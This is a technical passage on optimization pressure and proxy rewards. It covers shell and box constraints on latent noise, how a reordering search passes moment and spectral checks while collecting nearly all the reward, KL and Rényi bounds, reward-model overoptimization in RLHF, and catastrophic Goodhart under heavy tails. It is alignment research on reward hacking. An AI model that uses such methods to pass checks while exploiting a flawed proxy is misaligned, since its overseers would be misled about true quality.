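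The points whose reward is at least a fraction t of the maximum form a spherical cap around √d·w. *Measure Concentration for the Sphere*, a set of lecture notes, has a short argument for how small this cap is. Scale the sphere to radius 1 and join the cap to the centre, which gives a cone with a rounded end. The cone fills the same share of the ball as the cap does of the sphere. It also fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1−t²), centred on the middle of the cap's flat base, so

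chance of reaching a fraction t of the maximum ≤ (1−t²)^(d/2).

The cone fits only while t is at most about 0.71. *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces*, a textbook chapter, gives upper and lower bounds for every cap smaller than a hemisphere. They differ by a factor of 1/t, and for large d the upper one is close to

(1−t²)^((d−1)/2) / (t·√(2πd)).

Minus the logarithm of this chance is the optimization pressure, with the uniform distribution on the shell as the base distribution.

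| Fraction t of the maximum | Reward at d = 512 | Pressure in nats | Reward at d = 65,536 | Pressure in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 25.6 | 333 |
| 0.25 | 5.7 | 19 | 64 | 2,120 |
| 0.5 | 11.3 | 77 | 128 | 9,430 |
| 0.9 | 20.4 | 428 | 230 | 54,400 |

The pressure grows without bound as t approaches 1. With N(0, I) as the base distribution, the pressure at √d·w is finite, about 260 nats at d = 512, because a Gaussian vector can also reach a high reward by being longer than usual. Even this is far above the 32 nats at which optimization along w would raise an unconstrained vector's expected squared norm by two standard deviations.

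Random sampling can't get close to the maximum reward that the constraint allows. The best of a million draws has a reward of about 4.9, which is 21% of the maximum at d = 512 and 2% at d = 65,536. A gradient method can get much closer, because adding a·w to an ordinary vector and rescaling the result to length √d gives a reward of about a/√(d + a²) times the maximum. A single step of length a = √d therefore reaches about 71% of the maximum.

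### Balls and boxes

A ball constraint only requires the norm to be at most √d. *Controlling generative models with continuous factors of variations* (2020) uses one when searching for a latent vector that reproduces a given picture, because an unconstrained search ends in low-likelihood regions and produces unrealistic pictures. As d grows, the variance of the norm tends to ½, not to 0 as the paper states when justifying the constraint. Only the spread relative to √d vanishes. About half of all ordinary draws therefore lie slightly outside the ball.

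For a linear reward w·z, the ball and the shell have the same best point, because w·z is largest at the edge of the ball. The two constraints differ for rewards that are high near the centre, since only the ball contains the origin, which is atypical.

A box limits each coordinate separately. At d = 512, a limit of 4.3 on the size of every coordinate lets about 99% of ordinary draws through. The highest-reward point in the box is a corner, where every coordinate has size 4.3 and the same sign as the matching entry of w. Its reward depends on how w spreads its weight over the coordinates.

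| Constraint at d = 512 | Highest reward, equal entries in w | Highest reward, Gaussian-like entries in w | Highest reward, w along one coordinate | Admits the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius √d | 22.6 | 22.6 | 22.6 | yes |
| Shell of radius √d | 22.6 | 22.6 | 22.6 | no |
| Box with limit 4.3 | 97 | 77 | 4.3 | yes |
| Shell and box together | 22.6 | 22.6 | 4.3 | no |

A box on its own is a poor constraint for most directions, because its corners are more than four times as far from the origin as the shell. Combining the box with the shell stops a search from putting all of the length into a few coordinates. It doesn't stop a search along a w whose weight is spread over many coordinates, because the entries of √d·w are then of ordinary size.

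### Reordering an ordinary draw

Checking the average of the entries catches the all-ones vector. In an ordinary draw, that average is within about 1/√d of zero, so the all-ones vector's average of 1 is √d standard deviations too high. This suggests testing more of the vector's moments, the averages of powers of its entries. *InpaintSLat* (2026), which optimizes starting noise to fill in parts of 3D objects, penalizes noise whose mean, standard deviation, skewness (asymmetry) or kurtosis (weight of the tails) departs from the Gaussian value.

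A search can pass every check of this kind and still collect nearly all the reward. It takes a genuine draw x from N(0, I) and changes only the order of the entries, so that the largest entry of x goes where w is largest, the next largest where w is next largest, and so on. An example in five dimensions:

- The reward direction is w = (0.1, 0.7, −0.5, 0.4, −0.3).
- The draw is x = (0.3, −1.2, 0.8, −0.1, 1.5), with a reward of −1.70.
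- The reordered draw is (0.3, 1.5, −1.2, 0.8, −0.1), with a reward of 2.03.

The highest reward for any vector of this length is 2.10. The reordered vector has the same entries as the original, so its mean, its norm, all its other moments and the histogram of its entries are the same.

The cosine between w and the reordered vector increases with dimension. If the entries of w look like draws from a Gaussian, it is about 0.995 at d = 512 and 0.99995 at d = 65,536. The reward is then close to √d standard deviations, although the search only reordered the entries of the draw. At d = 512, there are roughly 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders.

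Reordering works less well for other directions. If the entries of w all have the same size and half of them are negative, reordering reaches about 80% of the maximum. If w lies along one coordinate, the search can only move the largest entry to that coordinate, for a reward of about 3 at d = 512. If all the entries of w are equal, reordering doesn't change the reward.

Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, show that several common penalties, including the norm penalty, amount to matching particular moments. They note that these penalties do not depend on the order of the vector's entries, and add a penalty on its frequency spectrum.

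### Checks that depend on order

A tester who knows w only has to check w·z, as before. Without w, the tester can look for patterns in the order of the entries, which the reordered vector takes from w. If neighbouring entries of w have a correlation of 0.2, as they might when the reward responds to broad patches of a picture, those of the reordered vector should have a correlation near 0.2 too. In ordinary noise this correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so a value of 0.2 is about 4.5 standard deviations from zero at d = 512 and 51 at d = 65,536.

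Spectral tests extend this idea to patterns at every scale. A Fourier transform rewrites the noise array as a sum of waves, and Gaussian noise spreads its power evenly over all frequencies. Seo and colleagues group the frequencies into bins and penalize differences in average power between bins. They prove that the penalty is small for nearly all genuine Gaussian draws when each bin contains enough frequencies.

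If w has all its energy in one group of k frequencies, a flat spectrum lowers the maximum reward from about √d to about √k. This follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, because the latent vector has a squared length of about k in that group. For d = 65,536 and k equal to 1% of d, the limit falls from 256 to 25.6.

This is a large reduction, but 25.6 standard deviations still correspond to 333 nats. Hwang, Min and colleagues (2026) also arrive at 25.6 in *NoiseTilt*. They consider the norm alone "too weak" as a criterion and whiten the reward gradient, altering it until it passes a long series of tests for ordinary noise. They assume the whitened gradient keeps a cosine of 0.1 with the original. At d = 65,536 its length is about 256, so it extends 25.6 standard deviations in the direction of the original gradient. Their method mixes a share of this vector into the fresh noise at each denoising step.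 By their rough estimate, a 10% share moves the noise 8.1 standard deviations, which is equivalent to choosing the best of about 10¹⁴ candidates.

Some tests shuffle the vector first, so they can't distinguish a reordered draw from an ordinary one. One of Seo and colleagues' penalties permutes the entries at random, cuts the result into blocks and checks that the coordinates within a block are uncorrelated and equally spread. Hwang, Kim and Sung also shuffle the vector before they compute its spectrum. A random shuffle erases any order a search has imposed, so a shuffled copy of a reordered draw has exactly the distribution N(0, I). These statistics may still influence a search when used as penalties, but Hwang, Kim and Sung warn that a low value of their loss does not guarantee that a vector is Gaussian.

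Even without shuffling, any fixed set of checks fails for most directions w, for the same reason that no test on a single vector detects the rescaled vectors described earlier. However elaborate a check is, if it passes 99% of random points on the shell, it also passes √d·w for 99% of directions w.

In *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, Hwang and Sung (2026) divided the Fourier coefficients into blocks of 16 and fixed both the sum of the magnitudes and the sum of their squares in every block, which makes 4,096 constraints at d = 65,536. They drew a million Gaussian vectors and moved each to the nearest point that satisfies all the constraints. The cosine between a vector and its adjusted version was never below 0.988. If √d·w resembles one of those draws, its adjusted version meets every constraint and still has a reward of about 253, out of a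 possible 256.

According to *NoiseTilt*, reward gradients usually have structure, unlike random directions. Order-sensitive checks are useful to the extent that this is true. They remove the part of the reward that depends on visible patterns in the noise, but a search can still reach the rest with noise that looks ordinary.

Pooling several outputs detects reordered draws made for the same w, just as it detects rescaled vectors that share a direction.

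### What the norm constraint does rule out

Without a constraint, a linear reward has no maximum, and a gradient search can push the latent vector outwards for as long as it runs. A shell constraint prevents this and also keeps the search away from the origin, so the decoder always receives an input with a norm typical of its training inputs.

Some decoders are quite sensitive to the norm of the latent vector. *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) scaled up the latent vectors of Glow, an image generator, and the images became steadily less realistic as the norm rose above √d. Stable Diffusion was much more sensitive to the norm than the other generators in the comparison. A norm constraint directly addresses this kind of failure and takes almost no compute. It doesn't help when the decoder mishandles patterned noise of the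 right norm, or when the reward has a shortcut that the optimizer can exploit.

### Limiting the distance from the start

A constraint on how far the search may move is much stricter. If the final vector must lie within a distance s of the starting vector, the definition of the Lipschitz constant gives

gain in reward ≤ L·s,

whatever the dimension. With L = 1 and s = 3, the reward can rise by at most 3, compared with a rise of about 22.6 or 256 on the shell. The norm can't change by more than 3 either, so an ordinary starting vector stays near the shell without a separate constraint.

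The limit has to be on distance, not angle. *Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion* (2026) generates candidates at a fixed angle from a base vector, all with the same norm as the base. If this angle is about 8 degrees (a cosine of 0.99), the candidates are 3.2 away from the base at d = 512 but 36 away at d = 65,536, and a linear reward could rise by about as much. The limit also needs to be measured from the original starting vector, because a search that takes the best candidate as its new base each round can turn through 90 degrees in a dozen rounds.

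A distance limit also caps only how much the reward can rise from that of the starting vector. A search that tries 1,000 starting vectors, keeps the best and then moves it a distance of 3 can reach an average reward of 6.2 if the reward is linear. The tester also has to know the starting vector to check the limit. A service that draws the starting noise itself can record it, but someone who receives only the final vector can check only its norm, not how far it has moved.

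The weakest part of the guarantee is again L. The examples in *MIRA* suggest that L may be large for some text-to-image models, in which case even a short move could raise the reward a lot. A limit on KL divergence does not depend on L, because it restricts how much more probable the search can make high-reward outputs, however far the latent vectors move.

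## Bounds from KL divergence and the tails of the reward

To bound the average reward using a limit on KL divergence, we also need to know how quickly extreme rewards become rare under the base distribution.

### From nats to reward

Let p be the base distribution, q the distribution of the search's results, and r a reward with mean m under p. For any λ > 0, reweighting p in favour of high rewards gives the tilted distribution

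p_λ(x) = p(x)·exp(λ·r(x)) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(λ·r(x)) over draws from p.

Putting p_λ into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(q‖p_λ) = KL(q‖p) − λ·(average of r under q) + log Z.

The left-hand side is never negative, so

λ·(average of r under q) ≤ KL(q‖p) + log Z,

with equality only when q is p_λ. This inequality is the core of the Donsker–Varadhan formula. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves it by the same steps for an agent that chooses among finitely many policies.

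The next step bounds Z. A reward is sub-Gaussian with constant σ if the average of exp(λ(r − m)) under p is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ, positive or negative. A normally distributed reward meets this condition exactly, with σ equal to its standard deviation. The condition makes log Z at most λm + λ²σ²/2, and dividing by λ leaves

(average of r under q) − m ≤ KL(q‖p)/λ + λσ²/2.

This holds for every λ > 0. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, which gives

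gain in average reward ≤ σ·√(2·KL(q‖p)).

If the base distribution is N(0, I) and r has Lipschitz constant L, then σ is at most L in any dimension. The shifted Gaussian N(a w, I) attains the bound for a linear reward, since it raises the mean reward by a with a KL divergence of ½a² nats. Best-of-n sampling comes close to the bound when the reward is normally distributed. The best of 1,000 draws gains 3.24 standard deviations on average, and the bound at the corresponding KL divergence of 5.9 nats is 3.44.

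The bound also limits how far q can be from p. By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, the largest gain over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1 equals the smallest average distance that draws from p must move to become draws from q. For a Gaussian base distribution, this distance is therefore at most √(2·KL), which is why mathematicians call the result a transport inequality. At 5.9 nats the distance is at most about 3.4, even in a space where typical vectors have length 256.

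The same argument with the opposite sign limits losses. If the true value is sub-Gaussian with constant σ_v, its average can fall by at most σ_v·√(2·KL), whatever proxy the search optimized. This guarantee is weak at ordinary budgets. At 5.9 nats, it allows a fall of 3.4·σ_v. Guaranteeing a fall of at most σ_v/2 requires a budget of 1/8 nat, which is less than the 0.19 nats used by choosing the better of two samples.

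Knowing something about the error's tails helps more. If the proxy reward is the true value plus an error that is sub-Gaussian with constant σ_e, the error can account for at most σ_e·√(2·KL) of the proxy gain, and any gain beyond that is a gain in true value. For example, if the proxy is normal with standard deviation 1 and σ_e is 0.5, the best of 1,000 draws gains 3.24 on average. The error accounts for at most 1.72 of that, so the true value rises by at least 1.52.

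### The KL divergence of an optimizing map

A deterministic search turns each starting vector z into a result T(z). If T is smooth and never sends two starts to the same place, there is a formula for its KL divergence. Let DT(z) be the matrix of derivatives of T. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which T expands small volumes near z, so the density of the results at T(z) is p(z)/|det DT(z)|. For p = N(0, I), the KL divergence of the results from p is then

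the average over z of [ ½‖T(z)‖² − ½‖z‖² − log|det DT(z)| ].

The first two terms measure the change in norm and the last measures compression. A shift by a·w preserves volume and adds ½a² nats of KL divergence through the norm terms. Replacing z with −z adds no KL divergence.

A shell constraint controls only the norm terms. If every optimized vector keeps the norm of its starting vector, those terms cancel and the whole KL divergence comes from compression, which can't be detected from the norm. Gradient ascent compresses volumes near a maximum. The Jacobian of a step of size η is DT = I + ηH, where H is the reward's matrix of second derivatives. H is zero for a linear reward, but near a peak the reward curves downwards, so each step pulls neighbouring vectors closer together.

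Suppose a search at d = 512 produces a Gaussian cluster of results around one maximum, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction instead of 1, while the squared norm still averages 512. The KL divergence is then 512·log 2, or 355 nats. If the results instead form a million separate clusters of this kind with equal weight, the divergence falls only by the logarithm of a million, to 341 nats. The squared norm has a standard deviation of 21, compared with 32 for ordinary draws, so a test for unusually long vectors would flag these results less often than ordinary draws.

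When several starting points end at the same point, their densities add up, and the formula gives too low a value. For example, the search that flips z only when w·z is negative changes neither norms nor volumes, so the formula gives zero instead of log 2.

KL divergence also counts compression that has nothing to do with the reward. Halving the spread of 100 irrelevant coordinates adds 32 nats, so the bound allows a gain of 8·L even though the actual gain is zero. A tighter bound uses the KL divergence between the two distributions of the reward itself. By the data-processing inequality, this divergence is never larger than the original one, and the proof above works for it unchanged. It's also much easier to estimate, because each sample is one number instead of 65,536. For either bound, the tester needs many results from the same search, because KL divergence compares distributions and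 can't be estimated from one final vector.

### Other divergences, and the step from proxy to true value

Mroueh derives the square-root bound for language models and concludes that no algorithm can exceed it, because σ depends only on the rewards of the original model's outputs. Rewards with somewhat heavier tails, which Mroueh calls sub-gamma, allow an extra gain of c·KL for some constant c. The squared norm of a Gaussian vector is one such reward.

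Mroueh also bounds several other measures of how far the best-of-n distribution q is from the base distribution p. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (q/p − 1)² over draws from p, and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that q and p assign to the same event.

| Measure | Bound for best-of-n | n = 16 | n = 1,000 |
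|---|---|---|---|
| KL(q‖p) | log n − (n−1)/n | 1.84 | 5.91 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | log(n²/(2n−1)) | 2.11 | 6.22 |
| Chi-squared | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 7.3 | 499 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| KL(p‖q), the reverse direction | n − 1 − log n | 12.2 | 992 |

If the proxy is never wrong by more than ε on any output, the true gain of best-of-n differs from the proxy gain by at most 2ε times the total variation, and so never by more than 2ε. A bounded error can therefore reduce the true gain by at most a fixed amount, however large n gets. Knowing ε is hard because the bound has to hold on every output, including strange ones.

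For reinforcement learning, where training changes the model itself, Mroueh obtains a bound on the true gain of the form σ·√(2·KL) − δ·KL′. KL′ is the KL divergence for the model that would be optimal for the true value, and δ is the rate at which the proxy's overestimation grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The bound allows the true value to decline, as it does in experiments, but this follows from the proof's assumption that the overestimation grows at least in proportion to KL′.

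### Measurements on language models

The square-root law began as an empirical finding. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and optimized language models against the proxies. As the KL divergence grew, the gold reward first rose like the square root of the divergence and later fell. They fitted the gold reward under best-of-n as D·(α − βD), where D is the square root of the KL divergence. This function peaks at D = α/(2β). Its αD term is the square-root law, and its −βD² term subtracts an amount proportional to the KL divergence.

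The start of such a curve depends only on correlation. When λ is small, tilting towards the proxy raises the true value by about λ times their covariance and costs about ½λ² times the variance of the proxy. Eliminating λ gives

gain in true value ≈ ρ·s·√(2·KL),

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true value under the base distribution and s is the standard deviation of the true value. A proxy with ρ = 0.6 therefore starts out with 60% of the gain that the true value itself would give. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) studies this small-KL regime and asks, before any optimization takes place, how much human-rated gain a fixed proxy will bring.

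How far the rise continues depends on the data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as having independent normal rewards with standard deviation σ. A proxy learns about them from M pairwise comparisons, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that no method can gain more than

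σ·√(2·min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The KL part is the bound derived above. The data part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ·√(2·log N). With 300,000 comparisons, extra KL divergence stops raising the limit at 13.3 nats if p = 1 and at 6.4 nats if p = 0.001. The model is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that rewards are independent and a proxy therefore cannot generalize from the responses in its training data to new ones.

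In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the labels. For each of 128 new prompts, the proxies chose among up to 8,192 responses, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. The smallest proxy's peak gold reward was nearly linear in √(log M), with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.992. A linear fit in M reached only 0.571, but one in log M reached 0.990, and log M and √(log M) have nearly the same shape over the tested range of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root's advantage is clearer for the larger proxies. The data are strong evidence that returns to more comparisons diminish quickly, but weaker evidence that the square root is the right form.

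Aouad and colleagues also found that the gold rewards for four prompts were not normally distributed. All four distributions were skewed left, with coefficients between −0.75 and −0.22. The square-root law seems to hold under moderate departures from its assumptions.

These experiments measure true value with the score of another model, called the gold model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) does the same, but repeats the cycle of training a proxy and optimizing against it. Its gold model has 7 billion parameters, and its proxies have 70 million and 160 million. Errors that the gold model shares with the proxies don't show up in such curves.

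KL divergence is also an indirect measure of where a proxy is reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that KL penalties keep a model near its starting point but don't account for where the reward model has data, so they may help only where the two regions overlap. The paper's method instead restricts the model to the region with reward data, and it avoided overoptimization at larger KL divergences than the penalties did.

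### When the reward has heavy tails

Every bound so far assumes that extreme rewards are very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for any heavy-tailed reward, a distribution can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the base distribution is arbitrarily small. Limiting KL divergence therefore doesn't bound the average reward in this case.

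The construction picks a high threshold t and a constant c. It raises the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, scaling up all those outcomes by the same factor, and scales down everything else to compensate. The average reward rises by at least about c, because a share c/t of the outcomes now has a reward above t. The KL divergence is approximately

(c/t)·log( (c/t) / P(r > t) ),

which is at most (c/t)·(−log P(r > t)) once t exceeds c. For a heavy-tailed reward, −log P(r > t) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. For an exponential tail it settles near c nats, and for a normal tail it grows like ct/2.

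The table shows the construction with c = 10 for a reward whose chance of exceeding t is t⁻³ for every t above 1. This reward has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Increase in that probability | KL divergence in nats | Gain in proxy reward | Largest possible change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10⁵-fold | 1.06 | 15 | 1.45·σ_v |
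| 1,000 | 1% | 10⁷-fold | 0.15 | 15 | 0.55·σ_v |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10⁹-fold | 0.020 | 15 | 0.20·σ_v |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10¹³-fold | 0.0003 | 15 | 0.02·σ_v |

The last column gives the transport bound for a sub-Gaussian true value. As t grows, the proxy gain stays at 15 while the bound on the change in true value shrinks. A larger c gives a larger proxy gain in the same way. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although the true value is no worse than without optimization. The optimized system behaves normally almost all the time and rarely produces an output with an enormous score, so a reviewer reading a few hundred outputs would probably notice nothing.

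Kwa and colleagues extend the result from distributions of rewards to language models that choose one token at a time, using the fact that the reward depends only on the finished text. The theorem proves that such models exist, but training may not find them. They think the reward and the KL divergence will more likely grow together under an ordinary KL penalty, which could still raise the true value. They consider the bad outcome likely if training holds the KL divergence at a fixed target.

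#### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also show that optimizing the proxy improves the true value v when the error e is light-tailed and independent of v. If the tails are lighter than exponential, optimizing the proxy tilts the distribution of v exactly as optimizing v directly would, because the tilting factor exp(λ(v + e)) splits into exp(λv)·exp(λe). If v has no upper limit, its average then grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

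The result depends heavily on the error being independent of the true value, which they doubt holds in practice. In their counterexample, the true value is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it has light tails and averages zero at every true value. As selection favors ever higher proxy rewards, the average true value approaches 1, because true values near 1 need the smallest error within that range to reach a given score. They state that the average returns to 0, but the limit is finite either way. If the error is instead nonzero only for true values between −2 and −1, the selected samples come from that range and their average true value approaches −1, which is below the average for a random draw.

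This example obeys the transport bound, because reaching the highest scores takes many nats. Light tails limit how fast the true value can fall, but they don't determine whether it falls. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward decline.

### How heavy the tails of real rewards are

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 texts from a chat model with Starling. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal. An outlier made Starling's scores on random tokens ambiguous, though they were still consistent with light tails.

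Sampling gives little information about outcomes rarer than one in 16,000 (9.7 nats), so they also ran an optimizer to find high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts. A chat model that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward, which is very little for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. This is evidence against extreme scores at low KL divergence in that model, although a stronger search might find some. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

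The sub-Gaussian constant σ can also be much larger than the standard deviation. A reward that is 1 for one output in a billion and 0 for all others has a standard deviation of about 0.00003, but its smallest valid σ is about 0.16. A tester who used the standard deviation as σ would set the limit nearly 5,000 times too low. Any bounded reward is sub-Gaussian, so the heavy-tail theorem formally never applies to it, but a rare shortcut with a very high score has much the same effect.

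If the latent vector is Gaussian, a small Lipschitz constant rules out both problems, because no region of latent space can then have a much higher reward than its surroundings. A reward such as exp(z₁), where z₁ is the first coordinate, has no finite Lipschitz constant and is heavy-tailed, even though z₁ is normally distributed.

### Weak and strong Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same question using correlation. They model the measure as the goal plus an independent discrepancy, and compute the correlation between measure and goal among the top share α of outcomes as α shrinks. They call the result weak Goodhart if this correlation goes to zero and strong Goodhart if it becomes negative.

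- With a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponential discrepancy, the correlation reaches exactly zero at a finite α. Stricter selection then neither helps nor harms the goal.
- With a normal goal and a normal discrepancy, the correlation goes to zero very slowly, and the average goal keeps rising.
- With the same evenly spread goal and a power-law discrepancy, the correlation turns negative. The average goal first rises and then falls back to its level without selection.
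- With power laws for both, the result depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal's tail is, the correlation approaches 1.

The correlation in the third case is negative because, under a power law, the expected overshoot beyond a threshold is proportional to the threshold. An outcome that does poorly on the goal needs a larger discrepancy to pass, so it tends to overshoot by more. The highest measures among the outcomes that pass therefore tend to belong to the worse ones.

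A vanishing correlation is not necessarily a warning sign. In the normal case, selection narrows the range of the measure among the selected samples, which lowers its correlation with the goal even while stricter selection still improves the goal.

For the third case they also give a rule of thumb, which is to select at least the top fraction √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. At ρ = 0.99 that is the top 14%, or 2 nats, and selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule doesn't hold for other tails. In one of their examples with two power laws, the correlation turns negative only at around the top 1 in 4 million, while the rule would have limited selection to about the top 1 in 256.

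If the discrepancy can depend on the goal, the average goal can even fall without limit. In their example, the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tails are heaviest for the worst outcomes, so the strictest selection picks mostly those outcomes.

### Caps on probability ratios

The construction of Kwa and colleagues makes very rare outcomes millions of times more likely. One way to prevent this is to require q(x)/p(x) ≤ C for every output x. This cap keeps the KL divergence at or below log C, but it is much stricter than a KL limit of log C. With C = 1,000, it excludes every row of the table above, including the last, which has a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

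Suppose an ordinary output is disastrous with probability one in a billion, and each limit is set at 6.9 nats, the logarithm of 1,000. The KL limit allows the probability of disaster to rise to about 36%. A limit on the Rényi divergence of order 2 allows 0.1%, and the cap allows one in a million.

The best strategy under a cap of C is to sample from the top 1/C of the base distribution, ranked by the proxy. Jessica Taylor proposed this strategy in 2016 and called an optimizer that uses it a quantilizer. Its average reward is finite whenever the base distribution's average reward is finite. Best-of-n sampling meets a cap of C = n because it makes no output more than n times as likely. For the reward in the table, taking the best of 1,000 draws increases the reward by about 12 at a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. Heavy tails therefore still make the proxy gain large, but a gain that large is no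 longer possible with almost no KL divergence.

The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 lies between the two kinds of limit. It tends to the KL divergence as α approaches 1 and to the logarithm of the largest ratio as α goes to infinity. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive the distribution with the highest expected reward under a Rényi limit. It gives no weight to rewards below some threshold t and weights those above it by (r − t)^(1/(α−1)), whereas a KL limit leads to exponential weights. They prove that the gain stays finite for a family of heavy-tailed rewards. Their bound rules out unlimited gains, but it doesn't shrink to zero with the divergence, so it isn't very informative when the allowed divergence is small.

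To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on proxy scores raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping each score's sign. This preserves the ranking and makes the tails heavy. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. All penalties had a weight of 1, and the Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the improvement may come from a stricter penalty overall. The heavy tails were artificial, and Zhang and colleagues agree that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

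In a latent space, if T is one-to-one, the logarithm of the ratio at T(z) is the expression in square brackets in the formula for an optimizing map. A KL limit restricts the average of this logarithm, while a cap on the ratio restricts it for every starting vector z. Even a shift by one unit along w violates any strict cap, because the ratio exp(w·z − ½) has no maximum. But with a cap of C = 1,000, fewer than one in ten billion shifted vectors exceed it, so a search could discard those vectors and lose almost nothing.

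A cap limits how many times more likely optimization can make an output than it was under the base distribution. If one output in a thousand from the base distribution triggers a flaw in the reward model, a cap of 1,000 allows every optimized output to trigger it.

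## Whether errors must lie close to typical points

A search that stays on the shell can still reach latent vectors on which the proxy reward is wrong, possibly without moving far. Suppose latent vectors are drawn from N(0, I) and one in a thousand triggers a flaw in the reward model. Then at least half of all latent vectors lie within a distance of 3.1 of one that triggers the flaw, regardless of the dimension or where the triggering vectors are. At d = 65,536, that distance is 1.2% of a typical vector's length.

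This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how fast a set must grow when you add all the points near it. Researchers have mostly used such inequalities to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them.

### The isoperimetric argument

Let E be the error set, meaning the latent vectors on which the proxy is wrong, and let μ be the probability that a draw from N(0, I) lands in E. The distance from z to the nearest point of E has Lipschitz constant 1, because moving z by some amount can't change that distance by more. Let m be its average. Inside E the distance is zero, which is m below the average. By the concentration inequality for such functions, this happens with probability at most exp(−m²/2). So μ ≤ exp(−m²/2), which gives

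m ≤ √(2·log(1/μ)).

An error set with probability e⁻ᵏ therefore lies, on average, within √(2k) of an ordinary draw, regardless of the dimension or the set's shape.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, give the sharp version, known as the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality:

P( z is within ε of E ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε ),

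where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. The two sides are equal when E is a half-space, which contains every vector whose component along some direction exceeds a threshold. No other arrangement keeps errors further from ordinary draws.

For μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so at least half of draws lie within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. For μ of one in a million, the distances are 4.75 and 7.08.

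| Dimension d | Typical norm √d | Distance 2.33 (1% error set) as a share of the norm | Distance 4.75 (one-in-a-million error set) as a share of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 164% | 336% |
| 128 | 11.3 | 21% | 42% |
| 512 | 22.6 | 10% | 21% |
| 65,536 | 256 | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The distances are the same in every row, so they become small relative to the norm only because the norm grows. Both distances are well below the shift of 8 that a norm test needs at d = 512. The inequality for points on the shell itself has nearly the same constants in high dimensions.

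The distance to errors grows only slowly as errors become rarer. Doubling it from 2.33 to 4.65 requires the error rate to fall from 1% to about 1.6 in a million.

### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), usually cited as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested the argument on data with a known geometry. The points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a classifier has to tell which sphere a point comes from. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million test points from each sphere.

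To look for errors anyway, the researchers started from random points and took gradient steps that raised the network's loss, returning to the sphere after each step. This shell constraint ensured that every point along the way was a possible draw from the data. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from starting points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, they found no errors with the same search after enough training.

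Their theorem says that if a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1−μ)/√n,

where n is the dimension. This is the Gaussian bound scaled to a sphere of radius 1. To see how close real networks come to it, they trained 60 networks with three different architectures. The measured distances were close to the bound throughout, for a network with 29 million parameters as well as for a much simpler one. This comparison covers only error rates high enough to show up in a million samples.

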